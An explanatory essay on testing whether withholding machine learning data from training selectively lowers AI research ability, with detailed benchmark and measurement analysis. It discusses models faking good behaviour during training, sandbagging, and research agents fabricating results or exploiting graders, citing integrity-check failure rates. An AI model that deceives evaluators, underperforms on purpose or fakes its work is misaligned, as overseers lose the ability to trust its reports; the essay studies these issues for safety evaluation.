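# Testing whether withholding machine learning data lowers AI research ability without lowering coding and reasoning

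## What withholding machine learning data is meant to do, and what a test must show

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It acquires its abilities from data, so a developer who wants a model to lack some ability can try leaving out the data that would teach it. To withhold machine learning data, the developer keeps machine learning research text, code and training tasks out of every stage of training. The developer hopes to get a model that programs and reasons as well as others do but is of little use for building better AI systems. One purpose is to limit AI self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. To test whether this worked, a tester compares a filtered model, trained without the machine learning data, with a baseline model, trained in the same way with the data left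 in.

### How training and filtering work

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer gathers a very large body of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to better predict the next token. The algorithm is usually a form of stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small corrections, each computed on one batch of text. In post-training, the developer trains the model on example answers, then typically sets it tasks and reinforces the attempts that score well. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one commercial model from the AI developer Anthropic, describes this sequence. The model's pretraining data contained public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models.

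Data filtering removes chosen material before the model trains on it. To remove a whole subject, a developer needs a classifier, usually a smaller model that scores whether each piece of text belongs to that subject. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used one to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and pretrained models from scratch on what remained. Filtering can also remove parts of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens of medical text. They report that, for the same loss of medical ability, this harmed wanted abilities less than removing whole documents did.

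Filtering the pretraining data alone would not be enough. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes models that skipped pretraining. After post-training, one with 14 billion weights still produced coherent reasoning on a competition mathematics problem, and one half that size did so on a programming problem. The models' abilities stayed close to what they had practised, and those trained on mathematics failed on code, and vice versa. So a developer who removes research papers from pretraining, but then post-trains on tasks such as speeding up a training script, may well restore much of what the filter removed. Synthetic data can also reintroduce filtered material, since a model trained on the machine learning literature can reproduce parts of it in text written for other purposes.

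A developer can also restrict an ability after training. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes control over the training data, changes to the weights, and guardrails around the deployed system. Claude Fable 5 has guardrails on AI research. According to Anthropic, classifiers look for requests about frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips, and pass them to one of the company's Opus models instead. These guardrails don't change Fable 5's weights, so any research ability they contain is still there. Withholding data is meant to keep the model from learning that ability, so that someone who got past the guardrails would not gain access to it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* gives a reason to prefer withholding for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Fine-tuning, which is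 further training on a small dataset, easily defeats the safeguards that developers add to such models after training.

### The 2023 proposal and its different aim

An early statement of the proposal, the blog post *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), addresses a different worry, that a model with harmful goals might behave well during training in order to be released. The post argues that to do this, the model has to know that it is a model in training, how gradient descent works, roughly what its own architecture is, how training differs from deployment, and what its overseers reward. If the overseers inspect its internal workings, it also has to know that such inspection is possible and roughly how it works. Most of this information is in the training data, so the post proposes removing it. In the crudest version, the developer drops the main forums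 for AI alignment research (research on making AI systems act as intended) and the machine learning section of the preprint server arXiv. The post guesses that this would remove about 80% of the relevant material.

The aim, then, is a model that knows little about itself and the safety measures around it. Limiting AI research ability is a separate aim, even when the deleted documents are the same. A model could know nothing about how its developers test for deception and still be very good at working out why a training run failed, while a model that is bad at research could still know that it is an AI being tested.

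The difference matters in practice for a tester. Under the forum copy of the post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, one reader called removing entire sites too crude and suggested searching for a narrow set of topics, roughly those about how developers will test AIs for deception. That might be enough for the post's aim, but it would hardly affect research ability. Another reader wanted a benchmark of how much a model knows about alignment, which also suits the post's aim but is little help in judging whether the model can run an experiment. A comment on a related post, *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs*, is more relevant here. It lists the ability to self-improve among the things developers might want to remove, and it points out that GPT-4's knowledge of coding does not reduce to a list of facts.

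The two aims conflict over whether to train the model on alignment research later. One objection in the 2023 post is that a model ignorant of alignment research cannot help with it. The post's answer is to check the ignorant model for safety first, then fine-tune it on alignment research under close monitoring. This order makes sense if the aim is to complete the safety checks with a model that cannot game them, but the fine-tuning may undo the withholding if the aim is to keep research ability low.

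The post's author also expects withholding the data to reduce general ability only slightly, but offers no measurement. The author grants that machine learning papers might improve general reasoning, as some evidence suggests code does, but would be surprised to see a large effect "at least for just LW/AF data and not ML arxiv" (LW and AF are LessWrong and the Alignment Forum). This expectation doesn't cover the research papers, which matter most to anyone who wants to limit AI research.

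### What AI research ability consists of

"AI research ability" covers several skills, not all of which come from machine learning data. For example, an engineer might want to know whether a new learning-rate schedule, a rule for how the size of corrections to the model changes during training, makes training cheaper.

| Part of the ability | In this project | Other work that uses it |
|---|---|---|
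| Knowledge of the literature | Knowing which schedules others have tried, and at what model size the gains disappeared | Little, apart from products built on machine learning |
| Experiment design | Tuning the old schedule as carefully as the new one; repeating runs to see how much results vary by chance | Product trials, performance benchmarks, any empirical science |
| Implementation | Writing the schedule into the training code and running it across many chips | Numerical software, data pipelines, distributed systems |
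| Debugging of training runs | Finding out why the prediction error jumps after two hours with no error message | Tracing faults, profiling slow code, catching numerical overflow |
| Judgment about what to try next | Deciding whether to drop the idea or spend the remaining budget on a larger run | Setting priorities in engineering generally |

Of the skills used in AI research, only knowledge of the literature is nearly specific to machine learning. Implementation is the least specific, since most of it is ordinary programming. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) notes that OpenHands, an open platform for software engineering agents, has become a common base for coding-oriented research work. It also warns that high scores on standard software benchmarks do not directly imply readiness for research coding, where the difficulty is writing code that correctly carries out the scientific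 idea. Research implementation therefore requires some skill beyond ordinary programming, though this is unlikely to be most of the skill involved.

Debugging and judgment each draw on both machine learning experience and general skill. A training run can finish without an error and still produce a bad model, and recognising this from the shape of a training curve takes experience that comes largely from machine learning. Changing one thing at a time is a more general debugging habit. Judgment is perhaps the hardest to classify. Some of it is tacit, and researchers write down only a fraction of what they tried and gave up, so it is unclear how much of it filtering the data could remove.

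This overlap makes selective filtering hard. A wide filter will also remove numerical code, statistics and chip programming, which people need for games, engineering simulations and finance, so the filtered model will be worse at all of these. A narrow filter leaves so much related material that the model may piece the research skills together from it.

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows that people contest the boundary even when a developer tries to draw it narrowly. Anthropic estimated that its restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*), but researchers still objected. One of them, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, complained that it would hamper the AI side of work on Alzheimer's disease. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border between frontier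 model development and other AI research, including much of safety research, is extremely blurry if it exists at all. Anthropic could promise to adjust its classifiers, but a developer who draws the line in the wrong place in the pretraining data has to train again to correct it.

Selectivity is also hard to measure, because most research tasks need several of these skills at once. Suppose that a task succeeds only if the model both writes working code and diagnoses the training run correctly, and that the two are independent. With invented numbers, let the baseline model manage the code 90% of the time and the diagnosis 80% of the time. It then completes

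0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

of the tasks. A filtered model that codes as well as before but diagnoses correctly only 40% of the time completes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of them. So does a model whose diagnosis is intact and whose coding has fallen by half, since 0.45 × 0.8 is also 0.36. On the research score alone nobody could tell these models apart, although the first is what the developer wanted and the second is just a worse programmer. A separate test of coding tells them apart immediately.

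### Three claims

A developer who says that withholding worked is making three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The first thing a test must show is that research ability fell. The filtered model must score lower than the baseline model on target tests, which measure AI research ability. This only works if the baseline model had some ability to lose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still puts the company's latest model well below its human researchers and engineers in automated AI research. A small experimental model will be much further below. If it fails nearly every research task even when trained with the data, its failures when trained without the data can't show that withholding the data lowered its ability.

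The second claim is that general ability did not fall. To check this, the tester needs comparison tests of ordinary coding and reasoning, on which the two models should score about the same. The developer wants a selective loss, meaning a larger fall on the target tests than any fall in general ability would predict. Suppose the baseline model solves 40 of 100 research tasks and 70 of 100 coding tasks. A filter that discards most numerical code lowers these scores to 15 and 45. Research ability fell, as the first claim requires, but the second claim fails because coding ability fell too, and the developer could have got much the same result by training a weaker model.

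The third claim is that the lost ability is neither easily recovered nor concealed. Suppose another filtered model also solves 15 research tasks and still solves 70 coding tasks, which satisfies the first two claims. If it then solves 38 research tasks after a day of fine-tuning on the withheld papers, the third claim fails. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in models trained on protein sequences, where the effect of filtering was reversed relatively easily. The paper concludes that other safeguards are necessary, such as control over who has access to the models and the data.

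How hard it must be to restore the lost research ability depends on who would try. A customer who reaches the model only through a developer's service can paste papers into the prompt, and someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model. A model running as an agent with web access could look the papers up. If the worry is self-improvement, this last case seems the most pressing, because the machine learning literature is mostly public and an agent doing research would normally have a search tool. A tester should therefore name the conditions under which the ability is supposed to stay lost, because the claim that it is hard to recover has no definite meaning without them.

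Concealment is a different failure, in which the model has the ability but the test doesn't reveal it. The system around a model can cause this. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Goldman reports, its safeguard on frontier AI development weakened the model's answers without notifying users, and the company made the safeguard visible only after protests. Before that change, an outside tester could have recorded poor research scores alongside excellent coding scores and concluded that the model had selectively lost research ability, even though the weights could still do the work. A model might also hide an ability without any help from its developer by deliberately underperforming, which evaluators call sandbagging.

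### The state of the evidence

As of early December 2026, no public study appears to have withheld machine learning data from a language model and then measured its AI research ability.

In the nearest experiment, O'Brien, Kitts and colleagues at Geodesic Research and Redwood Research pretrained models with and without text relevant to subversion, such as strategies for subverting safety measures and information about the defences. They report that knowledge of subversion fell significantly while general machine learning knowledge remained. This is encouraging for the aim of the 2023 post, but someone who wants to limit AI research would need to remove the machine learning knowledge as well.

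Most other evidence comes from filtering medical, biological and weapons-related text, and it is unclear how far it applies to machine learning. The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) offers some encouragement. In the work so far, filtering an entire scientific or engineering domain seems to build in more durable safeguards than filtering a niche topic, and machine learning is an entire domain. But programmers need the numerical code and statistics that surround machine learning much more than they need medicine or weapons chemistry, so good comparison scores in the earlier experiments are weak evidence that filtering machine learning data would produce similar scores.

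If a filter lowered a small model's AI research ability without lowering its coding and reasoning, that would not establish that the same filter would do so in a frontier model. The 2023 post considered the objection that a superintelligent model might infer enough of what the filter missed or removed to make the filtering irrelevant. Its author replied that nobody knew this, that it was highly unlikely that removal would have little or no effect, and that the downsides were small enough to make filtering worth doing even if it worked imperfectly. *Open Technical Problems* cites several lines of research in which language models were surprisingly able to infer general knowledge from the information that underlies it. It says it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

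## Choosing the AI research tests on which scores should fall

A target test is useful only if doing well on it requires machine learning knowledge that withholding could remove. Most tests of AI research are also long programming jobs, and a model can fail them because it mishandled a file or stopped too early. The best-known tests draw on public papers and competitions, so the withheld data may well contain their solutions. A tester therefore needs to know in some detail what a test consists of before interpreting a lower score.

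### Competitions, replications and measured improvements

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running commands and reading the results. For each competition, the agent gets the description and data, one graphics processor (GPU) and up to 24 hours. In one of the easier competitions, it trains a model on 3,947 online comments and predicts which of 2,235 others are insulting. The agent must submit a file of predictions made by a model it has trained, and the rules forbid it to write them from its own knowledge.

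Grading code then compares the predictions with the true answers and places the result on the competition's real leaderboard, which ranks it against the people who originally entered. The main score is the percentage of attempts good enough for a medal. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% of a competition with 1,000 teams or more, or in the top 40% of one with fewer than 250. In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. *The FM Agent* (2025) claimed top performance in 33 of the 75 competitions, although this figure comes from the agent's own developers.

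Winning a medal takes some machine learning knowledge, such as which kind of model suits the data and how to tell when a model has only memorised its training examples. But most of this is textbook material, and the score also depends strongly on other things, including the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. GPT-4o won medals in 0.8% of attempts with one general-purpose scaffold and 8.7% with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle. Part of the reason is that the general-purpose scaffolds tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its answer.

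Another is whether the agent hands in a usable file at all. With AIDE, o1-preview won about 1.9 times as many medals as GPT-4o, but it also produced valid submissions in 82.8% of attempts, against 54.9%. Among valid submissions only, the medal rates are

16.9 / 82.8 ≈ 20% for o1-preview and 8.7 / 54.9 ≈ 16% for GPT-4o,

so the ratio shrinks to about 1.3. This is a rough calculation, since the two models did not submit valid files for the same competitions. Still, it suggests that much of o1-preview's lead had little to do with machine learning. A tester who compares a filtered model with a baseline model should report valid submissions separately. Both models should also run in the same scaffold, preferably one that keeps them working but offers no machine learning advice. A scaffold designed for Kaggle may supply some of the know-how that the developer withheld.

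*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the experiments in 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference. The agent receives one paper, with some clarifications from its authors, and has to write the code from scratch. One of the papers, for example, introduces functional reward encodings, a method for training agents by trial and error. The agent may browse the web but may not use the authors' own code. In the original tests, it had 12 hours and one GPU. The testers then ran its code on a fresh machine, and another language model graded the result using a rubric that one of the paper's authors had helped write. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in all. Each is marked as met or not met, and the score is a weighted average of these marks.

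The best model in the main test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also tested people who held or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 reached 26.6%. The highest recent score is 93.0%, on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades the code without running it. Qwen reported this score for its own model Qwen3.8-Max, and *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites it. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on this version. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between o1's scores on the two versions (r = 0.48), so a model that scores 93% on Code-Dev may score much lower on the full test.

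PaperBench requires more current machine learning knowledge than MLE-bench does, but the paper the model is given supplies some of it. The paper explains the new method, so the model needs to know only what the paper leaves out, such as how to implement a standard algorithm that is named but not explained. A filtered model's score may therefore fall less on PaperBench than one would expect from a test made of machine learning papers.

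A model's score can also depend on whether it is made to keep working. When Starace and colleagues removed the option of stopping early and told the models to work step by step, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, which reversed their ranking. If a filtered and a baseline model respond differently to a prompt, a tester who tries only that prompt could mistake the difference for a loss of research ability.

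RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) has seven open-ended tasks in machine learning research engineering. According to Starace and colleagues, most of these tasks come with a scoring function, so the agent can measure its progress while it works. They note that agents in Wijk's study started ahead of human experts but fell behind over longer periods, as o1 did on PaperBench.

A scoring function makes grading objective, but it also makes trial and error more effective. A good programmer who knows little about neural networks can try twenty changes and keep the ones that raise the score. Withholding machine learning data will therefore probably lower scores less on such a test than on one where the model must judge for itself whether an experiment worked.

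Anthropic's own test suite has a similar task, in which the model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved an average speed-up of 50.67 times, while its successor, Opus 4.8, achieved 32.64 times. Anthropic interprets the transcripts as showing that Opus 4.8 typically judged its result good enough and stopped after one round of further improvements, while its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. The average thus fell by more than a third with little sign of lost ability. If machine learning data had been withheld from Opus 4.8 but not from Opus 4.7, a tester who looked only at the averages might have attributed the whole fall to the filtering.

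### Tracing a fall to the knowledge that a task needs

A tester can label each task, or each requirement within a task, by the knowledge it needs. If the filter removed machine learning knowledge, the filtered model's scores should fall most where that knowledge is needed and little elsewhere.

PaperBench's own categories help identify the requirements on which scores should fall, but they are not enough. The benchmark sorts its 8,316 requirements into three categories: Code Development (the code looks correct), Execution (the code ran) and Result Match (the output agrees with the paper). Execution accounts for 4,076 of them (49%), and meeting these often means running many jobs without losing track. But the knowledge needed varies a great deal within a category, as some requirements from the rubrics show.

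| Requirement, in short | PaperBench category | Suggested label |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale a reward to lie between 0 and 1, multiply by 32 and round down | Code Development | General: arithmetic and careful reading |
| Build an encoder-decoder network and a policy based on IQL, a reinforcement learning algorithm | Code Development | Machine learning: the programmer has to know or work out these designs |
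| Run a forecasting method on every model, dataset and training setup, and record the scores | Execution | General: persistence and job management |
| Show that removing one term of the method lowers its average score in every setup | Result Match | Mixed: depends on correct code, complete runs and sound evaluation |

A practical rule is to consider whether a competent programmer who had never studied machine learning could meet the requirement with the materials supplied. Two people should apply this rule independently before either model is tested, because seeing the filtered model fail a requirement could tempt them to label it "machine learning". If they disagree, "mixed" is probably the right label.

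Other researchers have done similar labelling for different purposes. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) sorts PaperBench papers by research field and technique, which would help to show whether a filter removed reinforcement learning, for example, more thoroughly than language modelling. Lin and colleagues labelled each of ARE-bench's 1,173 checklist items with one of 207 detailed research requirements, grouped into seven stages from literature survey to writing. These labels describe the research activity rather than the knowledge it requires, so a tester would have to add a second label for whether each item needs machine learning knowledge.

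Suppose a test has 200 requirements, 80 of which need machine learning knowledge, and a tester compares two filtered models with the baseline.

| Model | Machine learning requirements met (of 80) | General requirements met (of 120) | Total (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48 (60%) | 90 (75%) | 138 (69%) |
| Filtered model A | 20 (25%) | 88 (73%) | 108 (54%) |
| Filtered model B | 38 (48%) | 70 (58%) | 108 (54%) |

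Both filtered models score 54%. Model A lost machine learning knowledge and almost nothing else, while model B became worse at everything.

This works less well when requirements depend on each other. In PaperBench, later requirements in a rubric depend on earlier ones, but Starace and colleagues point out that the rubrics do not specify which. If the filtered model builds the network wrongly, its experiments may crash, and it then also fails the general requirements that follow. Model B might be such a case. To find out, the tester can give the model correct code for the machine learning part and see whether it completes the rest.

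Errors in grading also blur the result. The language model that graded PaperBench submissions agreed with human graders on 83% of requirements. Suppose that its errors are equally common in both directions. A true pass rate p then appears as

0.83p + 0.17(1 − p) = 0.17 + 0.66p,

and a true fall of 20 points appears as one of about 13. The problem may be worse for the requirements that matter most here. The judge's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.94 on Result Match but only 0.72 on Code Development, where much of the machine learning knowledge is likely to lie. A tester should have people regrade a sample from each label, without knowing which model produced the work.

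### When the withheld data contains the answers

Models can score higher on a benchmark if they saw the answers in training. Two models trained on the same data share this advantage, but in a withholding experiment only the baseline model has it. The filter removes papers, code repositories and Kaggle write-ups, and these contain the solutions to MLE-bench and PaperBench.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 40 of them with public solutions. The baseline model solves 30 of those 40 and 24 of the other 60, or 54 in total. The filtered model solves 16 of the 40 and 24 of the 60, or 40 in total. The filtered model scores 14 points lower, but the two models do equally well on the tasks without public solutions. The filtered model solves 40% of each group, so the whole drop could come from solutions that the baseline model had memorized.

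Whether this loss should count is debatable. Knowledge of the literature is part of research ability, and a model that has never heard of a useful technique is worse at research. But knowing that a technique exists helps with new problems, while remembering the winning entry for one competition helps mainly with that competition. If the purpose is to limit AI self-improvement, the loss that matters is in the ability to solve problems nobody has solved yet.

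Chan and colleagues looked for effects of memorisation in three ways. They measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition as the average probability that its base model gave to each successive token of the competition's page and most popular discussion posts, and found no correlation between familiarity and performance. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. They then compared medal-winning code with the top 50 public notebooks for each competition and found no plagiarism.

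These results are reassuring about GPT-4o on MLE-bench, but they may not hold for newer models. Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about future models and acknowledge that it is difficult to detect when a model reuses the general strategy of a winning entry. Starace and colleagues thought that memorisation was unlikely to affect how the models of early 2025 scored on PaperBench because the papers were so recent. That reasoning no longer applies to a model trained in 2026, and the original code for almost all of the papers is online.

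In a withholding experiment, the familiarity measure can also help test whether the baseline model has memorised the old write-ups. These should be more predictable to the baseline model than to the filtered model. Some of this gap will exist because the filtered model was trained on little machine learning prose, so the tester should also measure the gap on write-ups that appeared after both models' training data ended, which neither model can have memorised. If the gap on the old write-ups is much larger, the baseline model has probably memorised them.

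The more direct remedy is to use tasks whose solutions nobody had published when the training data ended, or tasks from unpublished work. A set of older tasks is also worth including, because a large fall on the old tasks and a small one on the new would suggest memorisation. The tester has to match the two sets for difficulty and subject. Otherwise, scores may fall less on the new tasks only because those tasks are too hard for both models.

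Web access during the test can undo this precaution. Starace and colleagues blocked certain websites for each paper, searched the agents' logs for those sites and disqualified 10 of 646 runs. A filtered model could find withheld material in any search, so the main measurement should be done without web access.

### What a ceiling does to the measurement

In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had passed the highest human performance thresholds on all but one of its automated AI research tasks, as two earlier models had. Anthropic had used these tasks to rule out dangerous research ability, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up AI research very much. Because recent models pass nearly all of them, the company no longer relies on the tasks to decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold. It has also stopped reporting results for most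 of the tasks that have a maximum score, since these no longer distinguish between recent models.

A test with a ceiling can hide a loss. In one of Anthropic's tasks, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out a calculation on a chip. The company treats a speed-up of 300 times as equivalent to 40 hours of human work, and Mythos 5 reached about 431 times. If withholding data reduced this by a quarter, to about 323 times, the filtered model would still pass the 300-times threshold, and a tester who counted only passes would record no loss.

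The same loss of ability lowers a percentage score less and less as the baseline score approaches 100%. One common way to model a test is to assume that ability adds to the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of solving a task. If withholding data lowers the log-odds by 1 on every task, a baseline score of 50% falls to 27%, but a baseline score of 98% falls only to about 95%. The second drop would be hard to detect with a small test, even though the loss of ability is the same.

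Scores without a maximum avoid the ceiling, but they are harder to interpret. On the kernel task, Anthropic equates a speed-up of 4 times with one hour of human work, 200 times with eight hours, and 300 times with 40 hours. If a model's speed-up falls from 300 times to 200, its score drops by a third when measured as speed-up but by four-fifths when measured in equivalent human hours. It is better to choose the unit before testing, so that researchers can't pick whichever makes the filter look more effective.

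Speed test results also depend on the hardware. Anthropic found that its language model training task had run on several types of processor. When it repeated the test on one fixed type, Claude Sonnet 4.6's speed-up rose from 22.33 to 35.52 times, a 59% increase with no change to the model. A difference that large would be enough to hide the effect of a filter, so the filtered and baseline models need to be tested on identical hardware.

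A test on which frontier models score near the ceiling may still be about right for the small models that a withholding experiment will often use. For example, MLE-bench includes 22 competitions for which an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. These might suit a small model for which PaperBench would be far too hard.

The tester should try candidate tests on the baseline model and prefer those on which it scores in the middle of the range. But if the tester keeps only the tasks that the baseline model solved, some of those successes will have been luck, so the filtered model would do worse on those tasks even if it were equally able. To avoid this, the tester can choose tasks using one set of runs and measure both models on new runs.

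### Harder tests and unpublished problems

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dealt with leakage by using two AI papers that were not yet public, whose authors supplied the main research questions. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model use, to answer the questions and write their own papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

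The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They also spent less than half of their model budget and ignored explicit limits on the length of the paper. Withholding machine learning data might worsen the first failure, since it takes experience to know when a small experiment is too poor to rule out an idea. Ignoring a length limit is a general failing, and a filtered model should be no worse at following one.

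As it stands, this test would be of little use for measuring a loss, because a baseline model whose papers are both rejected has no score to lose. Two papers are also too few, which the calculation of selective loss has to take into account. But the design could work with finer grading. Reviewers could compare papers by the filtered and baseline models, without knowing which was which, and score them for choice of experiment, soundness and interpretation. Kirgis and colleagues admit that their reviewers knew an AI had written the paper and might have preferred their own approach. Comparing two AI-written papers would lessen this problem, because any such prejudice should apply to both.

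Lin and colleagues test smaller pieces of research with ARE-bench, a set of 75 tasks drawn from researchers' real sessions with AI agents. The agent receives one request from the middle of a project, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the project's files as they were at that point, including failed attempts and outdated versions. In one task, two agents had to repair a training program. Both got training running again, but one met all 20 checklist items and the other met only 16 because it had changed parts of the method that the reference paper required. A tester could use tasks like this to detect damage to machine learning judgment that a check for crashes would miss.

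The strongest of seven models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, met every checklist item on 66.2% of the tasks, and five of the others stayed below 40%, so scores can still rise. But some of the difficulty has nothing to do with machine learning. Three models passed about 69% of the tasks when the checklist covered only the requested output and general norms, but their scores fell to between 28.4% and 40.0% when it also included requirements from earlier decisions and existing files. Many of the added failures may come from overlooking something in the files, so a tester would want to label them separately.

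ARE-bench's headline score can also make a small general decline look like a selective loss if the comparison tests give partial credit, because the headline score counts a task only if the agent meets every item. A task has about 16 items on average. A model that meets each item with probability 0.97, independently of the others, would complete 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of 16-item tasks. If the probability fell to 0.94, it would complete 0.94¹⁶ ≈ 37%, so a decline of three points per item would lower the task score by 24 points. In Lin and colleagues' results, the seven models differ by 40.4 points on complete tasks but only 13.1 points on individual items.

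For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them connected with United States national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Each of the 15 tasks gives the agent a paper with its code and data, the direction to pursue, and the conditions that the new paper must meet. Nine frontier agents attempted all 15 tasks. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, so a tester would again have to use the partial scores, which are the fraction of conditions met.

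Only three of the 15 problems in *Into the Unknown* are classed as scientific machine learning, so it is a weak target test as a whole. The other problems, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, could serve as a contrast because they involve the same long work of planning experiments and writing them up. If a model lost machine learning knowledge, its scores should fall further on the machine learning problems. The contrast is imperfect because some of the chemistry and materials problems also involve neural networks.

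*PaperBenchX* (2026), from UniPat AI, can serve as a similar comparison for PaperBench. In each of its 93 tasks, an agent reproduces a published experiment in a field such as chemistry or photonics, using that field's specialist software. The best of ten systems fully reproduced 13 of the experiments, and average partial scores ranged from 27.53% to 59.08%. If a filtered model did worse on PaperBench but held its score on *PaperBenchX*, a general inability to reproduce papers would be an unlikely explanation. The tester should leave out the robotics tasks, which overlap with machine learning. UniPat AI has released 12 tasks and kept the other 81 hidden to prevent leakage, so an outside tester would need its cooperation to run the full set.

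### Whether cheating counts as success

An agent can get a good score without doing the work by copying a solution, faking a result or exploiting a fault in the grading program. Of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown*, 114 failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check, most often because the paper described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. None of the other six agents' submissions passed.

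The ranking warrants caution because GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and a model may score work like its own too highly. Lee and colleagues analysed the judge's reliability, but a tester comparing a filtered model with its baseline would do better to use a judge that is not closely related to either.

How cheating changes the comparison is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that each model makes 100 attempts.

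| | Honest successes | Successes by cheating | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Filtered model | 35 | 25 | 40 |

If cheating counts as success, both models score 60% and withholding appears to have had no effect. If cheating counts as failure, the scores are 50% and 35%, a fall of 15 points. If the tester excludes the runs with cheating, the scores are 50/90 ≈ 56% and 35/75 ≈ 47%, a fall of 9 points.

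A filtered model could plausibly cheat more than the baseline, because it can do fewer of the tasks honestly. It could also cheat less if it knows less about how graders work, and the two effects may not cancel out.

Counting cheating as failure seems the best main rule for a claim about research ability, since a faked experiment does not improve an AI system. But a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly, so this rule can understate its ability. The tester should report the score under each rule and, where possible, close the loophole and repeat the affected tasks, because an honest success would show that the filtered model had the ability all along.

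Automatic checks for cheating need human review. When Chan and colleagues used a language model to inspect medal-winning runs, it flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's for writing the predictions by hand. Human reviewers found that every flag was false. If those runs had been counted as failures, o1-preview would have wrongly lost about a seventh of its medals. If such errors affected only one of the two models being compared, they would look like an effect of the filter.

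## Choosing the coding and reasoning tests on which scores should hold

If a developer reports a filtered model's general ability as one average over many benchmarks, readers can't tell whether the filter removed too much or the model is slightly worse at everything. Suppose the baseline model scores 60% in each of four areas: GPU programming, software engineering, science and history. One filtered model scores 36% in GPU programming and 60% in the other three, while another scores 54% in all four. Both average 54%. The first has lost much of a skill close to machine learning, and a narrower filter might preserve it. The second has a general weakness, which may have little to do with the subject of the withheld data. If the developer replaced the withheld data with other text that raised the history score, the average may not fall at all, even though GPU programming got worse.

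A tester therefore needs several comparison tests, ordered by how close their subjects are to machine learning, with a separate score for each.

### A ladder of comparison tests

When Rathi and Radford filtered medical text, they ordered their comparison tests by closeness to medicine. Biology was the closest, and they call it a canary because a filter that removes too much should harm biology first. The second group was science, engineering and mathematics outside biomedicine, and the third was subjects outside science. Filtering tokens lowered the biology score slightly and did not affect the other two. They also used a language model to remove medical documents from the biology and general texts on which they measured prediction error. Otherwise, the loss of medical knowledge would have made the filtered models look worse at biology.

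The fields closest to machine learning are numerical computing, statistics and GPU programming, so tests in these fields most need their machine learning tasks removed. KernelBench, a well-known test of GPU programming, asks a model to write fast versions of 250 calculations. According to *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), the 100 simplest include softmax, layer normalisation and loss functions, which are standard parts of neural networks. The model receives each calculation as code in PyTorch, a library for building such networks. A model trained without machine learning data could therefore do badly on KernelBench without being worse at GPU programming in general. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) offers a better comparison test, with 50 tasks from several fields, written in plain C. Some involve sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros and are common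 in scientific computing, so the test also covers some numerical computing. Some of its tasks come from KernelBench, and the tester should drop any that involve neural networks.

For statistics, *StatABench* (2026) covers methods including hypothesis testing, regression diagnostics and causal inference. It is a safer choice than a general data science benchmark because many of those require the agent to build a predictive model, as *Fisher-R1* (2026) points out. MLE-bench, a target test, requires this too. *DARE* (2026) has 100 more statistical tasks in R, which machine learning researchers use much less than Python. A lower score on these tasks would suggest that the model had lost knowledge of statistics, and not only familiarity with Python's machine learning libraries.

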